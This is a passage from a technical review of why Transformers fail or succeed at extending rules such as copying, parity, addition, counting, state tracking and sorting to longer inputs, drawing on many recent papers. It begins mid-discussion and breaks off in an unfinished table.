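Golowich and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if any one of the main assumptions is dropped. The most restrictive assumption is the limit on span, which the phrase lookup above violates because the earlier match can be anywhere. They remove this limit by giving related tokens the same position number, a technique called position coupling.

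To test the effect of $k$, they trained models on a version of parity in which each bit follows a marker and only bits whose markers belong to a special set are relevant. Training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens, with gaps in the position numbers so that models saw large distances during training. Models trained with at most 8 relevant bits were still nearly perfect at 500 tokens. Models trained with up to 10 or 12 were nearly perfect at the training lengths but did worse on longer inputs, especially those with many relevant bits. Accuracy fell quickly when a test input had more relevant bits than any training example, even at the training lengths.

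In another experiment, some models wrote the running parity after every bit, and others after every second, third or fourth bit. Writing less often shortens the output but makes each written token depend on more bits. Models that wrote after every bit did best on longer inputs.

Predictions in ordinary text also seem to need few distant tokens. After training on 64-token passages, a model had a perplexity of 17.6 with 64 tokens of context and 14.7 with 128. Giving the model five of the older 64 tokens improved its predictions about as much as giving it all of them. However, the researchers chose those five by how much worse the model predicted the correct token without them, which makes this result more likely.

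Altabaa and colleagues tested rules that depend on a few fixed positions, which the models had to work out from examples. Models trained on inputs of length 32 could still apply these rules at length 256. The relevant tokens were easy to find here because their positions were the same in every input, and in the experiment with markers because the marker was right next to its bit.

### Finding a token by its content

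Transformers often find tokens with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes this as a circuit of two heads. A head in an earlier layer stores, at each position, the token just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one. For example, when a model copying "a c d b" has just written c, the induction head attends to d in the input, because the position of d stores c. The circuit only has to look back one position and match tokens, so in principle it can work at any distance.

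In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of lookup by giving models a sequence of tokens followed by a phrase from it and asking for the tokens that came after that phrase in the sequence. After training on sequences of up to 30 tokens, Transformers lost relatively little accuracy at 100. Recurrent models did poorly beyond the training lengths because they had to store the whole sequence before they knew which phrase to look for. When the phrase came first, recurrent models generalized perfectly to longer sequences and did better than Transformers with NoPE or ALiBi.

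In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, models that learned a single lookup by content at length 32 could still do it at length 256. This contradicts the prediction from C-RASP, at least in the form they used, where counting over all earlier positions is the only way to move information. They proved that for some lookups with $m$-bit keys, a C-RASP program must grow almost as fast as $2^m$, while one softmax head needs a width that grows only with $m$. Models did not extend chains of two or three lookups to longer inputs. As inputs got longer, models also failed to learn these chains when the training and test inputs had the same length.

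Even a single lookup can become less reliable over longer distances. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that standard models with 1.7 billion parameters got worse at repeating a random sequence as the distance between the two copies grew.

### Copying strings that repeat themselves

An induction head goes wrong when the text it matches occurs more than once. Suppose the model has to copy the input d a b e a b f. For two points in the copy, the table shows which tokens follow the earlier matches.

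| Text the head matches | After writing d a b (next should be e) | After writing d a b e a b (next should be f) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | e, f | e, f, e |
| Last two tokens | e, f | e, f, e |
| Last three tokens | e | f |

If the head matches only one or two tokens, it gives e and f equal weight at the first point. At the second, the copy contains another match followed by e, so e gets two thirds of the weight and the model writes e instead of f. It then writes a, b and e again, and never reaches the end. Matching three tokens avoids the error here, but in general the head must match one token more than the longest repeated stretch.

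Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy a string by matching the last $n$ tokens. This method can fail when a stretch of $n$ tokens repeats. For random strings of length $L$ over $D$ symbols, the chance of a repeat, and therefore the error rate, is less than $L^2/D^n$. With 26 letters and $n=5$, this bound is about 8 percent at length 1,000, so random strings seldom contain the repeats that cause errors.

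In one experiment, researchers trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The Transformers' accuracy on whole strings fell gradually with length, much faster with RoPE than with ALiBi or NoPE. A variant called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads see only a few recent tokens and others see all earlier ones, was almost perfect up to 1,000. The accuracy of two recurrent models, Mamba and an LSTM, fell to zero almost as soon as strings exceeded the training length. To find out how the Hard-ALiBi model copied, the researchers inserted repeated sequences of tokens into the test strings. Repeats of up to four tokens hardly affected accuracy, but repeats of five or more lowered it, as expected if the model locates the next token to copy by matching five tokens.

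An alphabet of two symbols allows only 32 different sequences of five, so every string of 37 or more symbols repeats at least one. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues' models could copy strings longer than those in training when all the tokens were different, but not when there were only two symbols.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Under Repetition* that Transformers can fail to copy highly repetitive strings even within the training length. They trained six-layer Transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them with long runs of the same letter. When the string was a single letter repeated nearly 2,000 times, average accuracy was below 26 percent with each of five standard position encodings. The models received the correct earlier letters at every step, so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones.

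Copying such a string mainly requires stopping at the right length. Guo and colleagues proved that with NoPE, and with one way of computing ALiBi, rounding can remove information about the length of a long run. With eight significant bits, for example, a running sum of ones stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Once the run is long enough, adding a letter doesn't change the prediction, so a model that writes the last letter correctly then writes another instead of stopping. The proof assumes that the hardware rounds after each addition, so it may not explain the failures in their experiments.

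Guo and colleagues then let two-layer models find tokens by position. They encoded each token's distance from the start of the input or of the copy as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the model could find the next token by matching remainders instead of letters. The models had perfect accuracy up to 2,000 letters and averaged at least 98 percent from there to 5,000. On random and moderately repetitive strings, accuracy dropped sharply just past 5,005, the product of the four numbers, where the combinations of remainders start to repeat.

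Without such labels, finding a token by its position is difficult, even if it is the only token that matters. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the task of returning the token at a given position $k$. A Transformer can express this rule, but trained models averaged 60 percent at ten times the training length. Small errors in the weights shift the attention logits by amounts that grow with $k$ and $k^2$, so distant positions become harder to tell apart. Changing the model to keep the $k^2$ error from growing with input length raised the average to 85 percent.

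### Finding the most recent write

In last-write retrieval, a token's content shows whether it is a write, but not whether it is the last write. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* treats this task and copying with repeats as the two core obstacles to reliable length generalization.

Liu and colleagues call their Transformers' scattered errors "attention glitches". In their training sequences, one instruction in ten was a write, so the chance that the last 100 instructions included no write was about 0.003 percent well into a sequence. In the sparse test sequences, with one write in a hundred, it was 37 percent. In most training runs, the standard Transformer, which had 19 million parameters, made errors on sparse sequences or on dense ones, which contained many writes. The recurrent network made no errors on either, with only 133,000 parameters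 and 500 training steps, compared with the Transformer's 10,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers. Some changes to the design or training reduced errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably eliminated them. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked far better than anything else, and 6 of the 25 models trained this way made no errors. Training models to concentrate their attention also helped, but some heads then concentrated it on the wrong write instruction. In one length-generalization experiment, a head attended to the correct write instruction early in the sequence but to a wrong one later.

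*TRA* (2025) repeated the test with nine designs, most of which differed in how they represent position. All were perfect on sequences like those in training.

| Design | Sparse sequences | Dense sequences |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Seven other designs | 70–95% | 13–100% |
| Threshold relative attention, the paper's proposal | 100% | 100% |

These scores are probably for whole sequences, since guessing would get half of the single reads right. NoPE failed on dense sequences, where it had to pick the latest of many writes. If dilution by irrelevant tokens were the main problem, it should have done badly instead on sparse sequences, where the write is far away among hundreds of ignored tokens.

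*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers an explanation. A softmax attention model with fixed precision and no position encoding can express exactly the same rules as one whose heads always pick the earliest of several equally good matches, so it has no general way to find the latest write.

ALiBi favors recent tokens by lowering each logit by $m$ for every token of distance, but the same $m$ has to work whether writes are frequent or rare. When all instructions are writes, the latest gets more than half the weight only if $m$ is above about 0.35. With that penalty, the logit of a write 200 tokens back falls by about 70 relative to those of ignored tokens close to the read. Before the penalty, the head must therefore score writes more than 70 higher than ignored tokens, and this margin has to grow in proportion to the distance.

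### Adding numbers

To add two numbers, a model must find the right digits and account for carries that may come from far away. Suppose it reads two $n$-digit numbers separated by a plus sign, then an equals sign, and writes an $n$-digit sum from left to right. Whenever it predicts a digit, the matching digits are $n$ and $2n+1$ tokens back. These distances are 3 and 7 for three-digit numbers, and 50 and 101 for 50-digit numbers. The model therefore cannot rely on a distance learned from short sums. It also can't identify the right digits by their content, because the same ten digits keep recurring.

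Models often fail as soon as the numbers get longer. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), models with APE lost accuracy sharply between five and six digits. None of Altabaa and colleagues' models generalized binary addition to eight times the training length.

According to *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), models trained on three-digit sums got 10 to 15 percent of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training set made models nearly perfect at six digits. The paper suggests that these models reused the carrying mechanism they had developed for three digits. If so, the original models mainly lacked a way to find the digits in a longer sum.

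Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by putting a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7. A model can then find matching digits by looking for the same letter. When the digits were random, models given these labels could add numbers longer than those in training.

Random sums rarely test long carries. *Rational Transductors* (2026) explains that a pair of digits creates a carry if it adds up to more than 9, stops one if it adds up to less than 9, and passes one on if it adds up to exactly 9. Only one random pair in ten passes a carry on, so five such pairs in a row occur in about one of every 2,400 sums of 50-digit numbers. In most random sums, each digit of the answer therefore depends on only a few columns.

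Zhou and colleagues also tested sums with the longest possible carry, such as 381 + 619. Even with labels, models that wrote the answer from left to right did not generalize to 50-digit sums of this kind, since the first digit can depend on every column. Most models that wrote the lowest digit first had perfect accuracy at 50 digits once the training length exceeded 40 digits.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that writing the lowest digit first helps because the previous answer digit reveals the carry. If the digits in a column add up to 9, an answer digit of 0 means a carry came in and passed to the next column, and a 9 means no carry came in. Each new digit depends on five earlier ones: the two in its own column, the two in the previous column and the answer digit just written. Left-to-right models also generalized to long carries when the training data contained many of them.

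*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that models trained on sums of up to 40 digits have reached 98 percent accuracy at 100 digits with suitable formats and position encodings.

The letters in Zhou and colleagues' experiment only make it easier to find the digits that each answer digit depends on. They add no information about the sum and do not reduce the number of those digits, yet without the letters the models failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training. A rule therefore does not extend to longer inputs just because it depends on few tokens. The model must also be able to recognize the relevant tokens by their content or find them at a short distance that stays the same as inputs grow.

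## Experiments on rules that depend on every token

Marking each digit's place with a letter helps a model add longer numbers, but it doesn't help with parity, which depends on every token. Since 2020, researchers have tested small Transformers on many such rules, usually alongside recurrent networks.

### Tests on formal languages

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small models on 27 formal languages, each a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Most training strings had up to 50 symbols. At each position the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

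Transformers did well on rules that compare counts. On three such rules, including one that requires a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, models without position encodings got 93 to 100 percent of strings right at lengths 101 to 150. On parity, Transformers got 68.7 percent right within the training lengths and none beyond them. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps, got every string right.

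Transformers also failed on an even simpler language, strings of a's whose length is even. They classified every string correctly up to the training length and none beyond it. Without position encodings the task is impossible, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. When Bhattamishra and colleagues used a position encoding that alternates between −1 and 1, the model classified longer strings perfectly, but the same encoding failed completely when the length had to be divisible by four. Models that learned their own position vectors arrived at almost the same alternating pattern, but they had no trained vectors for longer strings. The alternating encoding doesn't solve parity, because zeros also take up positions, so a token's position doesn't give the number of ones before it.

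Transformers scored about 3 percent on longer strings of brackets with a maximum nesting depth of two or four, which led Bhattamishra and colleagues to suspect a general limit on nesting. Huang and colleagues' models later handled brackets nested up to 12 deep. The older argument for a limit relied on averaging identical vectors, and it fails if a special start token precedes the string.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape the machine can read and write anywhere. Training inputs had up to 40 tokens and test inputs had 41 to 500. The table gives the accuracy per output token, averaged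 over the test lengths. Each result is for the best of ten random starts and, for Transformers, the best of five position encodings.

| Task | Level | Guessing | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | regular | 50% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | regular | 50% | 52.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | regular | 20% | 24.2% | 100% | 100% |
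| Moves around a ring of five places | regular | 20% | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a string | context-free | 50% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Binary addition | context-sensitive | 50% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 55.5% |
| Sorting | context-sensitive | 20% | 91.9% | 27.9% | 99.3% |

The hierarchy predicts the results of the simple recurrent network well, but not those of the Transformer, which failed on three of the four easiest tasks and succeeded at sorting. Sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind. The one regular task that the Transformer solved, even pairs, depends only on the first and last tokens. The task is to determine whether the total number of neighboring pairs "ab" and "ba" is even, which resembles parity. But each such pair marks a switch between a and b, so the total is even exactly when the first and last tokens are the same.

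The partial success on the ring may have a similar explanation. Each move goes one place forward, one place back or nowhere, so forward and backward moves largely cancel. At 270 tokens, a typical random sequence ends about 13 steps from where it started, so a table of net distances learned from short inputs would still cover many cases.

Delétang and colleagues attribute the Transformers' failures to position encodings that take new values on longer inputs. This can't be the whole explanation for parity, which doesn't depend on token order. They tested five options, including no position encoding, and the Transformers without one still failed at parity on longer inputs.

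### Counting tokens and reading positions

Zhou and colleagues' models could count from one number up to another, which only requires knowing which number comes next and when to stop. Counting the items in a sequence is harder. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained models to write the running count at each token of a sequence such as a a a a. The training sequences had up to 50 a's, and the test sequences had 51 to 100.

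Each number was a single token, so a model trained only on counts to 50 would never have produced "51". When the list 1, 2, 3, … 100 was added to the training data, models recited it perfectly but still got none of the larger counts right. Chang and Bisk therefore started some sequences at a higher number. After "45", for example, the first a counts as 46. Models then used every number up to 100 in training without seeing more than 50 a's. Chang and Bisk also tested counting modulo 10, and sequences of mixed symbols in which the model had to count, at each token, how many times that symbol had appeared so far. The table gives the best accuracy of four-layer models on inputs up to twice the training length.

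| Task | NoPE | Sine and cosine waves | APE | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a given number | 46.1% | 48.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Count identical tokens modulo 10 | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Count own kind | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Count own kind modulo 4 | 91.8% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 39.8% |

No positional encoding worked for every task. The model with RoPE succeeded on the first task but failed when test sequences were four times as long as those in training. Older single-layer recurrent networks were perfect on nearly every task, while newer ones such as Mamba did much worse.

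The perfect scores on counting modulo 10 are weak evidence that Transformers can learn remainders, because all the tokens in that task were identical, so the count equals the distance from the first token. The successful models found the first token and subtracted its position from the current one, modulo 10. They could do this because their vectors for positions ten apart, such as 3, 13 and 23, were nearly the same. This is the alternating encoding with a period of ten instead of two.

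The task in the last row of the table is closer to parity, because the relevant tokens are mixed with others. However, each symbol occurred at most ten times in both training and test sequences, so a model could count the symbol and look up the remainder in a learned table, like the parity table that works only up to a count of 20. Models succeeded in selecting tokens over a longer range, but the test never required them to find the remainder for a new count.

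### Why a remainder is harder than a majority

Attention spread evenly over the input gives the model the fraction of tokens that are ones. To compute majority, the feedforward block only has to check whether this fraction is above one half, which works at every length. The answer for parity, however, changes with each additional one. As the fraction goes from 0 to 1, the answer changes 50 times for a 50-token input and 500 times for a 500-token input, and the changes occur at different fractions.

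A feedforward block with $w$ hidden units computes a function of a single number that has at most $w+1$ straight pieces. It therefore cannot represent many more than $w$ changes in its output, so a block with 1,024 units could handle parity for at most about a thousand tokens. Several layers can handle longer inputs, but they have to compute the remainder instead of storing the answers.

Counting errors also affect parity much more than majority. If a model overcounts the ones in a random 100-bit string by one, its majority answer is wrong only when there are exactly 50 ones, which happens about 8 percent of the time. At 10,000 bits this falls to 0.8 percent. The same error always makes the parity answer wrong, along with the remainder for any other modulus. A model that counts slightly inaccurately can therefore still do well on majority, and may even do better on longer random inputs.

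### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* groups problems into a hierarchy by the kinds of update they allow. Counting modulo a number is the third level.

| Level | Example in code | Algebraic name | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once values | let x = 4 | r-trivial | once the system leaves a state, it never returns |
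| Overwritten values | x = 4, later x = 2 | aperiodic | repeating the same update eventually stops changing anything |
| Values updated from themselves | x = x + 3 | soluble | repeating an update can go round in a cycle, as a counter does |
| Values swapped between variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | general finite | order can matter in ways that no set of counters captures |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. The levels come from a theorem, published by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes in 1965, that any system with finitely many states can be built as a cascade of simple units. Each unit in the cascade receives the input and the current states of the units before it. Write-once problems need only switches that turn on and stay on. Overwriting needs flip-flops, which perform last-write retrieval. The third level adds counters that wrap around at a prime number, and the fourth adds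 units that are sensitive to order and cannot be broken down further.

The paper also shows how many layers an idealized Transformer needs for each unit. One layer is enough for a switch, because a head only has to check whether a certain token has occurred. It is also enough for a flip-flop if a small bonus that grows with position makes the head attend to the latest write. This flip-flop construction uses saturated attention.

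A counter takes eight layers. To add up numbers modulo 3, the model first counts the ones and the twos. If there are seven ones and five twos, division layers reduce these counts to 7 mod 3 = 1 and 5 mod 3 = 2. Feedforward blocks then compute $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 5$ and reduce this to 2, which is also the remainder when the full sum, $7 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 2 = 17$, is divided by 3. Stacking the layers for each unit produces a whole cascade, so a saturated-attention Transformer can solve every problem on the first three levels.

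C-RASP covers much less, since it has no program for last-write retrieval or parity. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* proves that C-RASP contains the whole first level and part of the second, including brackets nested up to a maximum depth. If C-RASP describes the rules that Transformers extend to longer inputs, they should handle write-once values on those inputs.

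### When order matters

When a model adds numbers modulo 5, their order doesn't matter, so it can find the answer from how often each number occurred. Evenly spread attention supplies those counts. Order does matter when the model has to track swaps. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B C A, but doing the swaps in the other order gives C A B, so the counts alone don't determine the result. A sequence of 20 swaps of these two kinds has only 21 possible counts but more than a million possible orders.

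Counters are still enough for a model to track three objects. If the places are numbered 0, 1 and 2, swapping two of them moves the object at place $x$ to place $k_1 - x$, modulo 3, where $k_1$ is the sum of the two places' numbers. A second swap moves the object to $k_2 - k_1 + x$, and a third to $k_3 - k_2 + k_1 - x$. The model must therefore compute a sum modulo 3 with alternating signs. If some tokens mean "do nothing", it must also track whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, to know which sign comes next. One counter finds this parity at every position, and a second uses it to add or subtract. With eight layers for each counter, this takes 16 layers.

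This task is harder than parity alone because the second counter depends on the first being right at every position. No cascade of counters can track permutations of five objects, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the S5 word problem if TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Training on all four levels

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, turns the four levels into otherwise similar tasks. Each sequence assigns values to a few variables, and the model must give their final values. The researchers generated sequences that mix swaps with new constant values, then made the easier versions by changing the kind of assignment but kept the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same. In the write-once version, every assignment sets the variable to its initial value, so any earlier assignment to x gives the right answer for x.

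The models had 275 million parameters and were trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on sequences of up to 64,000. The recurrent models used two versions of GDN layers, one with a state that can change sign and one with a state that decays without changing sign.

- Transformers learned write-once and overwritten values at the training lengths but did not extend either reliably. With NoPE, accuracy fell as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. With RoPE it held up to about ten times that length and then fell.
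- Transformers did not fully learn sequences with swaps even at the training lengths.
- Both GDN versions extended the first three levels perfectly. They also learned swaps at the training lengths. The version that can change sign extended them to about ten times the training length, and the other got worse immediately.
- Models that combined GDN with attention behaved much like GDN alone.

The Transformers' failure on write-once values conflicts with the prediction from C-RASP. In the experiments on 125 languages in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, NoPE models generalized to ten times the training length on languages of this kind. Dilution does not obviously explain the difference, because the write-once version keeps repeating each variable's value, so the number of relevant tokens increases with sequence length.

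The input format may be part of the reason. In the theory, an assignment is one symbol, but StateBench writes it as several tokens, such as a name, an arrow and a number. To connect the number with the name, a model has to look a few tokens back, and C-RASP programs without position information can't generally do this. The guarantee for NoPE may therefore not apply to these inputs, and RoPE has no guarantee.

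The two studies also selected models differently. For each of the 125 languages, the researchers tried many model sizes and chose the one that did best on the longest inputs. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts until five models were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. That procedure shows what results are possible, while training a large model once on a standard amount of data gives a result closer to the usual one. RoPE also succeeded up to about 2,500 assignments, well past the 500 symbols at which the language experiments stopped. The StateBench result is strong evidence that being in C-RASP does not ensure success in practice, but not that the theorem is wrong.

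Theory and results also differ for GDN. The version that can change sign can represent every problem on the fourth level, but training did not produce a model that handled swaps at every tested length. The other version did better than expected on the third level, because an earlier proof that assumed exact arithmetic had ruled out parity for it. With rounding, the same update can switch the state back and forth between two values.

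The outcome of a typical StateBench sequence on the two harder levels depends on most of its tokens. At about three quarters of the steps, changing a variable's value would affect the outcome, compared with 8 percent on the two easier levels. Among sequences with swaps, models did worse on those with more of these steps. Training first on sequences with fewer of them made almost no difference, except for a small gain with RoPE at the training lengths.

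### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A model that has learned to update a running state should benefit from examples of any length, because each example shows the same update. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 200,000 training runs. One task was adding as many as 30 numbers modulo a number from 2 to 100, and the other was combining rearrangements of five objects.

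For each of three training signals, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task at the training lengths. The first signal gave only the final answer. The second had the model write all the running sums after reading the whole input. The third, aligned labels, required the running sum at each input token, so the model could not read back its earlier answers. The table shows how many examples a six-layer Transformer and a one-layer LSTM needed when lengths were spread evenly from 2 to 20.

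| Training signal | Transformer, parity | LSTM, parity | Transformer, modulo 5 | LSTM, modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 64 | not learned | not learned |
| Written steps | 744 | 13,400 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Aligned labels | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 80 |

Written steps reduced the data the Transformer needed for addition modulo 5 by a factor of more than a thousand. The model can compute each written sum from only the previous sum and one new number. With aligned labels, it has to compute the sum at token 20 from the inputs in one forward pass. The LSTM benefits most from aligned labels because they match its state at each token, whereas with written steps it has to remember the whole input before it starts writing.

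Neither kind of help enabled Transformers to apply the rule to longer inputs. On modular addition at twice the training length, their accuracy was close to chance for every modulus, training signal and mix of lengths, even with the largest training sets. LSTMs trained with aligned labels had perfect accuracy in nearly every setting.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from learning several lengths together. They added up the examples that separate models needed for each length from 2 to 10 and divided the total by the number that one model needed for all of them. A ratio above 1 means that examples of one length help with others. The ratio was far above 1 for LSTMs with aligned labels, but around 1 or lower for Transformers with every training signal. For Transformers trained with written steps on addition modulo 5, it was only 0.28, so a single model needed more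 than three times as much data as the separate models combined. Results were similar for Transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, two families of language models, and for the task with rearrangements.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that Transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from the amount of data needed and not from the weights. When the model writes out its steps, part of the difficulty may also be finding the right token, as in addition. The model writes the first sum after reading all $n$ numbers, so the next number it needs is always about $n$ tokens back. When every input had 30 numbers, this distance stayed the same, and the model learned addition modulo 5 from 34 examples. When lengths varied from 2 to 30, the distance varied too, and the model needed 1,700 examples.

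With aligned labels, the model doesn't have to search for the next token to process, because each answer belongs at the token it has just read. Transformers still needed far more data with these labels than with written steps, and still shared little of what they learned between lengths, so combining all the earlier tokens remains difficult.

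## What trained models compute instead of the rule

Ebrahimi and colleagues judged Transformers by how much data they need. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks by removing components, overwriting internal vectors or reading out what those vectors encode. They found that models with the same accuracy at the training length can work in different ways, only some of which extend to longer inputs.

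### Shortcuts

A Transformer could track a changing state as a recurrent network does if it had one layer for each update, or 100 layers for 100 tokens. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that gives the same answers with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the input length $T$. A shortcut is right on every input of length $T$, but the definition allows a different network for each $T$.

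"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proved that the pairwise grouping that can solve S5 works for any system with finitely many states, which gives a shortcut with about $\log_2 T$ layers for an input of length $T$. Each vector stores what a stretch of the input does to every possible state, so the model can process the stretch without first computing the state at its start. In the light-switch version of parity, for example, the stretch 1 0 1 1 turns "off" into "on" and "on" into "off".

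For systems built only from counters and flip-flops, a fixed number of layers is enough. But in this construction the feedforward blocks store the remainder for every possible count, so they have to get wider in proportion to $T$. (Units that compute a sine wave would avoid this, since their output repeats, but standard feedforward blocks don't have them.)

A Transformer needs very few layers to track some systems. Suppose each token moves a piece one place left or right along a row with a wall at each end. With a small change to the standard design, two layers are enough to work out where the piece is. One adds up the moves, and the other finds the last time the piece was at a wall, because moves before then don't affect where it is now.

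Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds shortcuts by training models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems. They used random sequences of 100 tokens, with the correct state given at every position. For every system, the best of 20 runs got more than 99 percent of states right at some depth, though the S5 problem needed 13 layers. Training was unstable. On parity with two layers, the best run scored 99.8 percent and the median run 83 percent. In a model trained on the row with walls, some attention heads concentrated on the moments when the piece was at a wall, as in the theoretical construction.

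These shortcuts failed even when the input length stayed the same. Liu and colleagues trained parity models on 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on 40-bit strings with different shares of ones. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half, with errors concentrated on strings whose number of ones was rare in training. A model that counts the ones and looks up whether that count is odd or even would fail in this way. Only about one random 40-bit string in 11 million has 36 or more ones, so training gives such a model almost no chance to learn the answers for those counts.

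The models made more errors on low counts than on high ones, which a simple lookup table does not explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models also linked counts to positions, because a low count usually occurs early in a training string. Randomly shifting the positions during training did improve accuracy on low counts. In tests on strings of up to 128 bits, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length. Random shifts and removing the position encoding both helped, but neither made the models reliable, whereas an LSTM made no errors on any of these tests.

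Liu and colleagues did not find a count inside the parity models, so counting is a hypothesis that fits the errors. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a model could also compute parity by pairwise composition. Such a model would handle unusual counts, but it would run out of layers on long inputs.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) found that as recurrent networks learned parity, their internal states for strings with the same parity merged. The Transformer's hidden vectors showed no clear merging, although its attention patterns did. The lack of clear merging in the hidden vectors is consistent with counting, which keeps a string with three ones distinct from a string with five, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

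### Two ways to track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas identified mechanisms more precisely. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. The main experiments started from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

Some of the trained models used an associative mechanism, which is pairwise composition, layer by layer. The rest used a parity-associative mechanism. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then computed the rest by composition. The researchers found no model that updated the state once per layer, and none that solved the three-object problem in a fixed number of layers, although such a solution exists.

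Researchers told the mechanisms apart partly by overwriting the models' internal vectors. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the correct answer changed, then restored the original vectors for the first few positions at one layer and checked whether the model went back to its original answer. In associative models, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, because information about the first rearrangement spreads to later positions as the layers combine longer stretches. In parity-associative models, restoring vectors in the middle layers brought back part of the answer but not its parity, which the model had already computed.

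They also trained linear classifiers to read the arrangement and its parity from the vectors at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy on the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth in both kinds of model. The classifiers could read parity from an early layer in parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in associative ones. Parity-associative models also had heads that attended mainly to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. These tests rule out some mechanisms, but the researchers stress that a model could pass them and still work somewhat differently from the idealized algorithm.

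Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then got much worse, but associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models still got parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong, so the error came from the composition that computes everything except parity. In a small experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on sequences that got longer in stages, and all five mastered 25 rearrangements. The two that learned the associative mechanism could then handle 50, but the other three could not.

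Associative models need seven rounds for 100 rearrangements, and seven rounds are enough for 128, so a lack of rounds does not explain why these models fail just beyond 100. Sequences longer than 128 need an eighth round that joins positions 128 places apart, a distance that never occurs in training. A model may therefore find a general method but learn only the rounds that its training length requires.

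The architecture and the starting weights affected which mechanism a model learned much more than model size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Some runs that differed only in the order of the training data ended with different mechanisms. Training on parity first made models more likely to learn the mechanism that extends less well to longer inputs.

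### Two ways to sort

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper split. The models read 16 different whole numbers in random order and wrote them from smallest to largest, so at each step a model had to find the smallest number above the one it had just written. The models had two layers, one attention head per layer, and no position encoding. All reached perfect accuracy at length 16 early in training.

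The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The others, which they call two-stage, got almost no sequence right. When both layers started with weights of the same scale, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. On longer inputs, two-stage models sorted almost perfectly, even when the input contained every number in the vocabulary, while single-stage models failed. Perfect accuracy at the training length therefore didn't reveal which algorithm a model had learned.

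In a single-stage model, attention goes mostly to the correct next number but partly to others slightly above it. At the training length, attention covers about 3.6 numbers on average. Gatmiry and colleagues think the feedforward blocks then pick the answer out of this mixture. This fails when the numbers are close together, and single-stage models could not sort a run of consecutive numbers such as 41 to 56, even at length 16.

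Crowding is rare in short inputs but becomes common as inputs get longer. For numbers from 1 to 256, the table shows how the gaps between neighbors in the sorted list shrink as the list grows.

| Numbers in the input | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Chance that two gaps in a row equal 1 |
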